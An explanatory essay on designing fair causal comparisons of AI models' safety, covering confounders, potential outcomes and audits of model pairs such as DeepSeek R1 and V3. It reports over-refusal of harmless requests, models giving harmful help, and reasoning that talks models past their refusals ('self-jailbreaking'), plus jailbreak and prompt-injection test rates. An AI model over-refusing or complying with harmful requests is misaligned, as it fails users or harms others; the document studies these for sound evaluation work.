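# How to compare two AI models fairly when asking whether one capability makes them more or less safe

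## Why two models are compared, and why the comparison misleads

Researchers who want to know whether a capability makes a language model more or less safe usually compare a model that has it with one that doesn't. The capability might be step-by-step reasoning, image input or the use of tools such as a web browser. The researchers send both models the same harmful requests, count how often each one helps, and attribute the difference to the capability. This method takes few resources and works with models that companies have already released, but two released models almost never differ in only one way.

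Take an invented pair. Model A answers directly, while model B writes out its reasoning before it answers. On a test of harmful requests, A gives real help 4% of the time and B 8%. It is tempting to conclude that reasoning doubled the danger, and perhaps it did. But someone who knew the history of the two models might offer any of these explanations instead:

- B's developer spent less effort on teaching it to decline harmful requests.
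- B learned by copying the outputs of a stronger model, and those outputs were solutions to mathematics problems, with no refusals among them.
- B started from different web text.
- B is a quarter of A's size.
- A's company puts a filter in front of its model, or adds hidden safety instructions, and B's company does neither.
- The testers looked for harmful material in B's reasoning as well as in its answers, so they had more text in which to find some.
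- The test had only 200 requests. The gap is then sixteen bad answers against eight, which luck alone could produce.

Several of these can be true together, and they may affect B's rate in opposite directions. Limited refusal training might add six percentage points while reasoning subtracts two. B's rate would still be 8%, but reasoning would have made B safer, the opposite of what the comparison seems to show.

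### How developers make a chat model

Most of the explanations on that list come from how developers build these systems. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a neural network processes an enormous amount of text and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues text fluently and has learned a great deal about the world. Two base models can already differ in ways that matter for safety. For example, some developers filter dangerous knowledge out of the training text, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, and others leave it in.

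Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to produce those answers. In preference training, people or another model compare several answers to the same request and judge which are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the preferred and rejected answers. For mathematics and code, developers also use reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether the final number is right.

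Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers can make it part of other stages by mixing refusals into the fine-tuning examples, ranking a refusal above a compliant answer in the preference data, or rewarding refusals during reinforcement learning. They differ in how much of this they do and when. A model can be capable without any refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards.

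Post-training can also take far less computation than pretraining. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that pretraining the model underlying InstructGPT, an early chat model from OpenAI, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and preference training took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. Developers now rely much more on post-training for new capabilities, so this proportion is out of date. But the figures still show that changing how a model behaves can take little computation, so two models of similar ability can easily differ in what they refuse.

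Many models also go through distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher. Some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples from the teacher, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If those examples are all solved equations, the student doesn't learn from them how to refuse a request for help with a weapon. A released model's lineage is the full chain of parent models and training steps behind it.

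### What reasoning, images and tools add

A reasoning model is a chat model trained further to write a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before its answer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods for this training: fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. None of these methods has to include examples of refusals. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, rewarded its model R1-Zero for correct answers and proper formatting, not for avoiding harm. The model's accuracy on a competition-mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

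Even closely related models differ in more than reasoning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family with a Think model and an Instruct model, the second of which answers without a reasoning trace. Both are built from the same base model and go through the same three types of post-training, but the data differ. Instruct's data include extra examples of calling software functions and encourage short answers. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out that the smaller Instruct model's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so even the "non-reasoning" model has had some reasoning training.

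A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the word tokens. The developer then trains the two together on captioned pictures and questions about pictures. Other developers include images from the start of pretraining. Either approach can also change the weights that handle ordinary text requests. And if all the refusal examples were text, the model was never trained to refuse a harmful request that arrives as a picture, such as a photograph of a handwritten note.

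A tool-using agent can search the web, run code or operate a computer. Part of this ability comes from training, for instance on examples of well-formed function calls. The rest comes from scaffolding, the software around the model that carries out its calls, returns the results and keeps notes between steps. An agent and a plain chatbot may therefore differ in their weights, their software or both. The kind of harm may also differ, since an agent can carry out a harmful act as well as explain how to do it.

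### How safety tests work

Testers usually assemble a set of harmful requests, such as for instructions to make a poison or for a fraudulent letter, and record the model's response to each. Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so they use an automated judge, typically another language model with a written rubric, which also makes mistakes. The unsafe rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that the judge marks as giving real help. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) defines this rate relative to a specified model, prompt set and evaluation protocol. A model with an unsafe rate of 4% on one test can therefore have a different rate when the prompts or the judge change, even though its weights are the same.

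A model that refused everything would have an unsafe rate of zero but be useless. Testers therefore add harmless requests that look like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Lowering the unsafe rate often raises the over-refusal rate, sometimes sharply. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained versions of one reasoning model got perfect scores on the simplest of the harmful-request tests. Their over-refusal rates, which a comparison of unsafe rates alone would miss, were 41.2% and 36.4%, against 1.6% for the model they came from.

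Frontier models have lower rates of harmful help and over-refusal, but we still need both rates to see what has changed. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation), Claude Opus 5 gave harmful help in 3.66% of cases, compared with 2.54% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But Opus 5 also had a lower over-refusal rate, 0.09% compared with 0.35%. It seems slightly more willing to answer in general, which is a different finding from being less safe.

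### Confounders and mediators

Researchers want to compare the same model with and without the feature, keeping everything else the same (statisticians call the two results potential outcomes). They usually have two models with different development histories. Some of the differences between the models distort the comparison, while others are part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

A confounder is something that differs between the two sides of a comparison and affects the outcome, but is not a result of the thing under study. A mediator is something that the thing under study changes and that in turn affects the outcome. Suppose an insurer finds that drivers who took an advanced driving course crash less often. Older drivers may be more likely to sign up, and they may crash less anyway. Age is then a confounder, because the course does not affect it. The course also teaches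 people to drive more slowly, which prevents crashes, so speed is a mediator. The insurer should compare drivers of the same age, but should not limit the comparison to drivers who go at the same speed, because that would leave out part of the course's effect.

In the invented pair of chat models, refusal training is a confounder if B's developer did less of it. The length of B's answers is more plausibly a mediator, because reasoning may lead to longer and more detailed answers, and a longer answer to a harmful request has more room for usable instructions. An evaluator who cut both models' answers to the same length to make the comparison fair would hide some of reasoning's effect on safety.

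Weak refusals can be either a confounder or a mediator. If B's developer left refusal examples out of the data, that was a separate choice from adding reasoning, and it confounds the comparison. But B may have learned to refuse well and then partly lost that ability during its reasoning training. In that case the weak refusals are a mediator, part of the effect of giving a model reasoning in this way. Both histories end in the same 8%, so more testing on harmful requests cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires knowing the model's lineage or running an experiment.

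Refusal training can matter quite a lot by itself, judging from *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which varied the wording of the safety examples across four model families. Models trained on a rationale alone, without a statement of refusal, answered far more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and they still seldom complied with harmful ones. Telling the models to think step by step produced only small and mixed changes, though such a prompt is a weak substitute for reasoning training. The wording of the safety examples, which few outsiders would ever hear about, affected over-refusal more than the prompt to reason did.

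Confounding can creep in even when there is only one model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 both through its programming interface and on its consumer website, and two things changed between the settings:

| Claude Opus 5 | System prompt | Thinking | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | None | On and off, pooled | 3.66% | 0.09% |
| Consumer website | Near-final production prompt, with safety instructions | Always on | 1.46% | 0.47% |

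Anyone who used these rows to estimate the effect of thinking would mistakenly include the effect of the safety instructions. Estimating the effect of the instructions has the same problem, since thinking may account for some of the fall in the unsafe rate. Anthropic attributes the fall to the system prompt, which is plausible, but these two rows alone aren't enough to establish the cause.

### Who needs the answer

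Developers need to know why a reasoning model is less safe than the model it is compared with, because the remedy depends on the cause. If reasoning itself raises the unsafe rate, a company might train the model to consider safety in its reasoning trace, or switch reasoning off for some products. If the model had too little refusal training, the company can add more and keep the reasoning. A developer who mistakes the cause may hold back a useful feature and leave the real defect in place.

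Independent evaluators have the same problem with less information. Latif and colleagues say existing comparisons are hard to interpret because released models can differ in training data, scale, objectives and the settings in which they run. Outsiders often cannot check for these differences because most companies publish little about how they build their most advanced models.

Regulators have begun to give comparisons between models a formal role. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers companies a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a signatory skip independent external evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference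 model. The company must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on capability benchmarks apart from minor increases, and there must be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The glossary also lists controlling for confounding variables as one mark of a valid evaluation.

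A regulator deciding whether model B is fit for sale needs to know B's unsafe rate more than the reason for it. The cause becomes important when someone uses a gap like the one between A and B to justify a rule about the feature, such as extra testing for every reasoning model.

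## Stating the causal question before choosing the models

"Does reasoning make models less safe?" can mean at least three things. A company that already runs a reasoning model may want to know how switching reasoning off would change the unsafe rate (the effect of use). A developer with an ordinary chat model may want to know how training it to reason would change that rate (the effect of training). A customer choosing between two finished models may only want to know which has the lower unsafe rate (the difference between releases). These quantities can differ in size and even in sign, so an evaluator who picks the models before the question can easily measure one and report another.

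In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues scored 49 models on emotional support, including whether a model holds back advice when it should. Comparing different models had suggested that reasoning hurts. They withdrew that conclusion after switching thinking on and off within each of 11 models and finding an average change of +0.17 on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57. They were right to withdraw it, but they also conclude that tuning a model for reasoning makes no difference, which this test can't show. Reasoning training could have changed a model's behavior equally with thinking on and off, and switching between the two would not reveal that change.

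### Four unsafe rates for one model

Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, introduce potential outcomes with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. The transplant caused his death if he would have survived without it. His doctors see only one of the two outcomes, so medical researchers usually compare averages over groups of patients.

A researcher can test how reasoning affects a language model by running the same weights with and without it. The effect of reasoning training is harder to test, because someone has to train a second model without it.

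Write Y(t,u) for the unsafe rate on a given set of prompts with a given judge. Here t is 1 if the model has had the training that gives it the feature and 0 if it hasn't, and u is 1 if the model uses the feature when it answers and 0 if it doesn't. Take model B from the invented pair, the reasoning model with an unsafe rate of 8%, and suppose we could see all four of its rates:

| Model B (invented figures) | Answers directly (u = 0) | Reasons first (u = 1) |
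|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training (t = 0) | Y(0,0) = 10% | Y(0,1) = 12% |
| Reasoning training (t = 1) | Y(1,0) = 13% | Y(1,1) = 8% |

Training B to reason and letting it do so changes the rate by Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), or −2 percentage points. Subtracting Y(1,0) and adding it back splits this change into two parts:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

−2 = (8 − 13) + (13 − 10) = −5 + 3

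The effect of use is −5 percentage points and the effect of training is +3. Perhaps the training weakened B's refusals, while writing out its reasoning helps B detect harmful requests. A developer who knew only the total effect, −2, would think reasoning had made B a little safer. But a customer who turned reasoning off to save money would get an unsafe rate of 13%, higher than if the developer had never trained B to reason.

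Y(1,0) is easy to mistake for Y(0,0) because both describe a model that answers directly. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which compares Anthropic's Claude with thinking on and off, warns that Claude with thinking off is not the same as its base model.

The difference between releases adds another term. Model A had an unsafe rate of 4%, so B's rate is four points higher. Subtracting and adding the 10% that B would have had without reasoning gives:

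8 − 4 = (8 − 10) + (10 − 4) = −2 + 6

The six points are the gap that confounders would have produced between A and B anyway. Latif and colleagues measured a real gap of this kind between the final 7B versions of Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, Think's unsafe rate was 7.6% and Instruct's was 3.9%. They declined to attribute the gap to reasoning because the two models also differed in other ways.

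### Telling an untrained model to reason

Y(0,1) is the unsafe rate of a model that uses the feature without having been trained for it. For reasoning, this usually means an ordinary chat model instructed to think step by step. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, using three OpenAI models and 200 harmful questions. The newest model, text-davinci-003, discouraged the harmful behavior in 78% of its direct answers but only 25% of its step-by-step answers. The two older models discouraged it in only 19% of their direct answers, and the instruction lowered their rates by one and four points. Such a large drop as the newest model's doesn't seem to be the rule, since *Refuse without Refusal* found only small and mixed changes from a similar instruction in more recent models.

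Y(0,1) also gives a different way to split B's total:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

−2 = (8 − 12) + (12 − 10) = −4 + 2

The effect of training is now −4, although it was +3 before, and both figures are correct. Reasoning training makes B less safe when it answers directly and safer when it reasons. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a factorial design can estimate it. Anyone who reports an effect of training therefore has to say whether the models used the feature during the test.

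*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reasoning training. It started every answer with "Let's think step by step", including answers from models without that training. It therefore estimated Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), the effect of the training when answers start with that phrase. The results don't show how the trained models behave when they answer directly.

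Y(0,1) doesn't exist for some features. A text-only model can't take a photograph as input, and a written description of the photograph would be a different treatment. Tools are less of a problem, because a researcher can often connect a model without tool training to the same software.

### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For a released model, a simple version has these arrows:

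- From the developer to the data, the refusal training and the feature, because the developer chooses all of them.
- From the data to capability and to safety.
- From refusal training to safety.
- From the feature to capability, and from capability to safety. A more capable model may give more usable instructions for causing harm, or may be better at recognizing a harmful request.
- From the feature directly to safety. This arrow stands for every other route, such as the loss of refusals that the model had learned earlier.

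In the graph, confounding is a path from the feature back to the developer and then forward to safety through the data or the refusal training. Giving both models the same data and refusal training blocks these paths. But capability lies on a forward path from the feature to safety, so choosing two models with equal capability would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Lost refusals are harder to assign to one effect. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) attributes the failures it describes partly to models becoming more compliant after harmless reasoning training, which belongs to the effect of training in the notation above. It also attributes them partly to reasoning that understates the harm of a request, which belongs to the effect of use.

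If the question is the effect of training, any refusals that B lost during its reasoning training are a mediator, and a researcher who adjusts for them removes some of the training's harm from the estimate. Models can lose refusals even when the training data look harmless. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies this loss using 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. A keyword search flagged 146 of them, nearly all because they mentioned the poison ricin in a scientific context.

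If the question is the effect of using reasoning, the same loss of refusals should not count, because it happened during training, before B wrote any reasoning about the request. When a researcher tests one set of weights with reasoning on and off, the loss affects both conditions and cancels out. But a researcher who can only compare B with its parent, the model B was trained from, has to find another way to remove it.

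One way would be to give B more refusal training until its rate with reasoning off returned to the parent's 10%. If reasoning still lowered the rate by five points, B would score 5% with reasoning on. Comparing that with the parent's 10% gives −5, the correct effect of use. But the same adjustment would hide the effect of training, because B and its parent would both score 10% with reasoning off, even though the training actually added three points.

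Even "the same refusals on both sides" can be vague, because a developer could restore refusals with more examples or with a system prompt, and B might respond differently to each. *Mediation effects that emulate a target randomised trial* (2019) describes this problem in medicine, where the many ways to improve people's mental health could lead to very different conclusions about its effects.

### What counts as "reasoning"

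The notation Y(t,u) assumes that t = 1 refers to a single treatment. The statistician Donald Rubin made this assumption explicit in 1980. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that Rubin required that one unit's outcome not depend on other units' treatments, and that the treatment not come in different versions that would change the outcome.

Hernán and Robins apply the requirement to heart transplants. If a trial's protocol doesn't say how to match patients with surgeons, one hospital might give its high-risk patients to experienced surgeons and another might ignore experience. Both would follow the protocol, but far more patients could die in the second hospital. A protocol can't specify everything and doesn't need to. A protocol for exercise, for example, doesn't have to say whether people should run clockwise or counterclockwise around the park. Experts have to judge which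 details matter, and they may be wrong.

"Reasoning" can refer to different changes to a model, and their effects can differ. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses the word for the thinking variant of one model, a larger thinking budget in another, and a prompt to reason in a third. The thinking variant raised accuracy by about five points, while the prompt lowered it from 30.0% to 27.4%.

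For safety, the method of training seems to matter a great deal. Cho and colleagues tested three reasoning models that all descend from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One learned by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The other two, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, learned by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. Weighting all 1,418 harmful requests equally, the published rates give these changes from the parent:

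| Reasoning model | Training | Change in unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues' own 32B model | Reinforcement learning | +4 points |
| OpenThinker-32B | Copied reasoning traces | +15 points |
| s1.1-32B | Copied reasoning traces | +34 points |

Reinforcement learning and copied traces are clearly different treatments. The two models trained on copied traces are also 19 points apart, so even "copied traces" is too vague to define the treatment. The structure of the traces may be one reason for the gap. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with a different reasoning structure made reasoning models much safer.

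The effects of reinforcement learning vary too. Latif and colleagues tested five versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, each with different data and objectives. The base model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 39.0%. The rate was 10.3% for the instruction-following version, 35.1% for the mathematics version and 55.7% for the general version.

An average effect over several versions depends on the mix, and *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) points out that it applies only where the versions occur in the same proportions. For example, Cho and colleagues report that reinforcement learning lowered the unsafe rate by 3.2 points on average, and conclude that it maintains safety. Their average covers six training runs. Two started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that was already unsafe on 62.6% of the largest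 prompt set, and their unsafe rates fell by about 9 and 20 points. The unsafe rate rose in the other four runs. Three of those started from instruction-tuned chat models, with increases of 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0 points. These increases are small, but they are more relevant than the average to a developer with a chat model.

### Pearl's objection

Researchers disagree about whether a causal question must specify how the cause is changed. Hernán and S. L. Taubman argued that "the effect of obesity on mortality" is undefined, since diet and exercise might change a person's risk of death differently even if they led to the same weight. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl disagrees. He defines the effect of a state as the result of a minimal intervention that sets the state and leaves everything else alone. For example, we can say that tire pressure affects how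 bumpy a ride is without specifying how the pressure changed. Pearl treats the side effects of practical interventions as a separate matter. Knowing the state's own effect also helps predict what many different policies would do. If smoking had no effect on cancer, for example, no cigarette tax could reduce cancer by reducing smoking.

Pearl's approach suits the effect of using reasoning fairly well. A researcher can turn a reasoning trace on or off without changing the weights, which is close to a minimal intervention. But nobody knows how to give a model the ability to reason without changing anything else about it. Every available method has side effects, and the gap between +4 and +34 points suggests that these side effects can be larger than any effect the methods share. Reasoning ability may have an effect of its own, but for now a researcher who studies training should specify the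 training recipe.

The researcher should also say what training, if any, the comparison model received. Cho and colleagues compared each trained model with its untouched parent. This attributes to reasoning any harm that further fine-tuning would have caused anyway, and they note that fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens safety. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, used a stricter control. They had one teacher model answer the same prompts with reasoning on and off, then trained some student models on the reasoned answers and others on the direct ones. They measured accuracy, but the design would work equally well for safety. The two groups of students differ in both training and use, so the comparison estimates Y(1,1) − Y(0,0).

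### Which prompts, and for which decision

The size of an effect, and even its sign, can depend on the choice of prompts. OpenThinker-32B's rate was 17.6 points above its parent's on Cho and colleagues' largest set, 1,000 varied harmful requests, but 1.1 points below it on 178 requests for hate speech. The weighting of prompts also matters, since the average increase for the two models trained on copied traces is 24.8 points if every request counts equally but about 19 if each of the five prompt sets counts equally.

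The right way to weight harmful requests depends on the decision the comparison will inform. A company deciding whether to turn on reasoning in a homework app should use the kinds of harmful requests its students send. A government worried about skilled attackers should include disguised requests, even if they are rare in ordinary traffic.

Hernán and Robins recommend describing a target trial, the randomized experiment that the researcher would run if there were no practical obstacles. To study reasoning, the researcher might start with twenty instruction-tuned models, fine-tune ten chosen at random on mathematics problems with reasoning traces, and fine-tune the other ten on the same problems with only the answers. The researcher would then test all twenty as customers would use them, on the same 2,000 harmful requests and with the same judge. Few researchers could afford this trial, but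 to write it down they must choose the starting models, the training on each side, how the capability is used in testing, and the prompts. They can then see which parts of the trial their real comparison lacks.

The decision that the result will inform determines which quantity to estimate, and the quantity determines the design:

| Question | Quantity | Decision it serves | Design that can answer it |
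|---|---|---|---|
| What is the effect of use? | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | Whether to switch the feature on in a product | One set of weights with the feature on and off, for example with a thinking toggle |
| What does asking an ordinary model to use the feature do? | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | Whether to add a prompt such as "think step by step" | One model without the feature's training, with and without the prompt |
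| What is the effect of training when the feature is off? | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | Whether an upgrade is safe for customers who won't use the feature | Two training runs from one parent that differ only in the feature's training, both tested with the feature off |
| What is the effect of training when the feature is on? | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | Whether to train for the feature or rely on prompting | The same two runs, both tested with the feature on, if the untrained model can use it |
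| What do training and use do together? | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | Whether to add the feature to the next model | The same two runs, with the feature on in the trained model and off in the other |
| What is the difference between releases? | B's unsafe rate − A's unsafe rate | Which of two existing models to use | Both released models, with the same prompts and judge |
| What does the feature do across the industry? | Average of Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) over the recipes in use | Whether to make a rule for every model with the feature | Many trained pairs, covering the main recipes in realistic proportions |

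## Checking what else differs between two released models

Most evaluators cannot afford to train their own models, so they have to work with released ones. Before sending either model any harmful requests, they can learn a good deal about how the two differ by reading what the developers have published.

### How to audit a pair

The evaluator should first identify the exact checkpoints. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, and companies often release several under nearly the same name. "DeepSeek V3" could mean the December 2024 model or the later V3-0324, and "DeepSeek R1" could mean the January 2025 model or the later R1-0528, so a comparison of R1 with V3 could refer to at least four pairs of models. The evaluator should also record each model's numerical precision. Alibaba's Qwen team released one model in two official versions, which Willison lists at about 438 and 220 gigabytes.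 The smaller version stores each weight in fewer bits, and a hosting company may run either.

The evaluator then looks for a common ancestor of the two models, using technical reports and model cards (the pages of basic facts that developers publish with their models). If one model was trained from the other, only that further training can account for differences in their weights. If both were trained from the same base model, the evaluator has two courses of post-training to compare, and either could have strengthened or weakened refusals. If the models have no common ancestor, or the documents don't go back far enough to show one, they may differ at every stage of training, including the web text they were first trained on.

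What the evaluator finds goes into a table, with a mark for each difference:

| What to record | Where to look | Usual mark |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Model card | Confounder |
| Parent model | Model card, technical report | Confounder |
| Training data | Technical report | Confounder, except for data that teach the feature |
| Refusal training | Technical report, system card | Confounder if the developer chose it separately, mediator if the feature's training weakened it |
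| Training rewards | Technical report | Confounder if they reward harmlessness, part of the feature if they reward correct reasoning |
| Release date | Release notes | Unknown, because it stands in for changes that nobody has listed |
| Serving provider and precision | The evaluator's own records | Confounder |
| Filters and hidden instructions | Seldom published | Confounder if they differ, otherwise unknown |

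The evaluator marks a difference as a "confounder" if it would exist without the feature and as a "mediator" if the feature produced it. If the documents don't show which it is, the evaluator has to mark it "unknown" and treat it as a possible confounder.

### DeepSeek's R1 and V3

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, made an early comparison of this kind, a month after DeepSeek released R1. They paired R1 with V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. They also paired R1-70B, a smaller model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with Llama 3.3, the Meta chat model it was built on. As a fifth model they added o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Converted to the share of unsafe outcomes, their results were:

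| Test | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 61.2% | 48.4% | 47.1% | 54.0% | 29.9% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 85.4% | 92.6% | 72.9% | 77.7% | 19.1% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 17.8% | 50.4% | 29.6% | 56.8% | 4.6% |
| Phishing a simulated victim | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | 84.6% | 73.9% | 82.1% | 74.6% | 56.6% |
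| Prompt injection (planted instructions) | 34.3% | 40.2% | 25.1% | 39.0% | 15.5% |

R1 was safer than V3 on two tests, less safe on three and equal on one, so even the direction of the difference depends on the test. o3-mini also reasons before answering, yet it had the lowest rate on every test. On cyberattacks, R1 and o3-mini are 73.5 points apart, about ten times the gap between R1 and V3. Something other than reasoning therefore has a very large effect on these rates. Zhou and colleagues suspect that R1 had too little safety training, but they also note that OpenAI does not disclose all of o3-mini's safety mechanisms, so a filter could equally be part of the cause.

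DeepSeek has published enough about R1 and V3 for a proper audit of how they differ. It built both models from *DeepSeek-V3-Base*, a base model with 671 billion parameters, so R1 is not simply V3 with reasoning added. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, then used R1-Zero's reasoning traces, among other sources, to start training a second model, which also went through reinforcement learning. It then returned to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered many kinds of prompts and included safety training.

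| | V3 | R1 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and size | V3-Base, 671 billion parameters | The same | No difference |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 million examples | About 800,000 examples | Reasoning examples are the feature, the rest is a confounder |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code, writing, role-play and other prompts | Reasoning problems, then many kinds of prompts | Reasoning rewards are the feature |
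| Safety training | Extent unclear | Part of the last stage | Confounder if it differs |
| First release | December 2024 | January 2025 | Little room for other changes |
| Filters | Depend on the host | Depend on the host | Unknown |

R1 and V3 share a parent, which removes several confounders and makes them a better pair than most. But R1 got any refusals it has from its own post-training, so a gap between the two models does not show that reasoning training removed refusals that V3 still has.

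DeepSeek made R1-70B by fine-tuning Llama 3.3, so the difference between these two models is easier to interpret. It reflects everything that DeepSeek's distillation did to Llama, including any harm that further fine-tuning of any kind would have done. R1-70B was less safe than Llama 3.3 on five of the six tests but resisted jailbreaks slightly better, so Zhou and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that distillation reduced safety on all six.

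### When the comparison model has learned to reason

An audit should also check whether the comparison model lacks the feature. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to help generate V3's fine-tuning data for mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles. This reasoning training is easy to miss because V3 answers without a separate reasoning trace.

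The internal R1 model's answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek did not copy them directly. To keep R1's accuracy in shorter answers, it trained an expert model for each field on two versions of every problem, one with the original answer and one with R1's answer and a system prompt that encouraged reflection and checking. Reinforcement learning then taught the expert to combine both styles without the prompt. Finally, DeepSeek had the experts write many answers and kept the best ones to train V3.

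V3's test scores are consistent with this history. It solved 39.2% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 16.7% for DeepSeek's previous chat model and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that R1's fine-tuning also borrowed from V3, reusing its examples for tasks other than reasoning. The pretraining data for V3-Base, the parent of both models, included a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and with it many reasoning traces. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text to that data, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

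V3 has already had some reasoning training, so it is not a model with t = 0 in the notation of the previous section. Comparing it with R1 shows only the effect of R1's additional reasoning training, which will usually be smaller than the full effect. In model B's invented rates, reasoning training raised the unsafe rate of direct answers from 10% to 13%. If the comparison model had already received enough of that training to reach 12%, the apparent effect would shrink from three points to one. A small difference between R1 and V3 is therefore weak evidence that reasoning training is harmless.

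The problem also affects models other than DeepSeek's, such as Olmo 3 Instruct, which started from a Think model. Evaluators can check the technical report, which sometimes names the model that generated the training data. If it doesn't, an unusually high score on competition mathematics from a model that supposedly does not reason is a reason for suspicion. Checking that the comparison model produces no hidden reasoning during the test is useful but insufficient, because it doesn't show how the model was trained.

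### Five families in one study

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) tested 18 models, including five pairs that each set a reasoning model against a chat model from the same developer. In each of three runs, every model received 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The researchers scored each model by its calibration:

calibration = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

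A model's calibration is 1 if it refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful prompts and 49% of the harmless ones, so its calibration was 0.47.

| Reasoning model / chat model | Calibration | Difference (95% interval) | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 0.71 / 0.54 | +0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) | Separate post-training, with V3 learning partly from R1-type output |
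| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.74 / 0.72 | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | The reasoning model is less than half the size |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 / 0.83 | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.30) | Separate product lines, with size, data and refusal training unknown |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 0.43 / 0.65 | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.14) | Separate post-training, with refusal training unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 0.52 / 0.65 | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) | A newer generation, with size, data and refusal training unknown |

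The score differences were calculated before rounding, so the second row does not subtract exactly. The researchers conclude that reasoning did not improve calibration in four of the five families. They treat the QwQ and Gemini differences as indistinguishable from zero because both are below 0.14, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect. The intervals reflect chance variation in which prompts the researchers drew. They do not account for the differences listed in the last column, which more prompts would not reduce.

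The audit gives little support to a claim about reasoning. The researchers recognized the size mismatch in the QwQ pair and checked that dropping the pair left their conclusion unchanged. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would have matched QwQ's size exactly. The researchers call the remaining four "clean pairs", but these are clean only in that no size mismatch is known, and OpenAI and Google do not publish their models' sizes.

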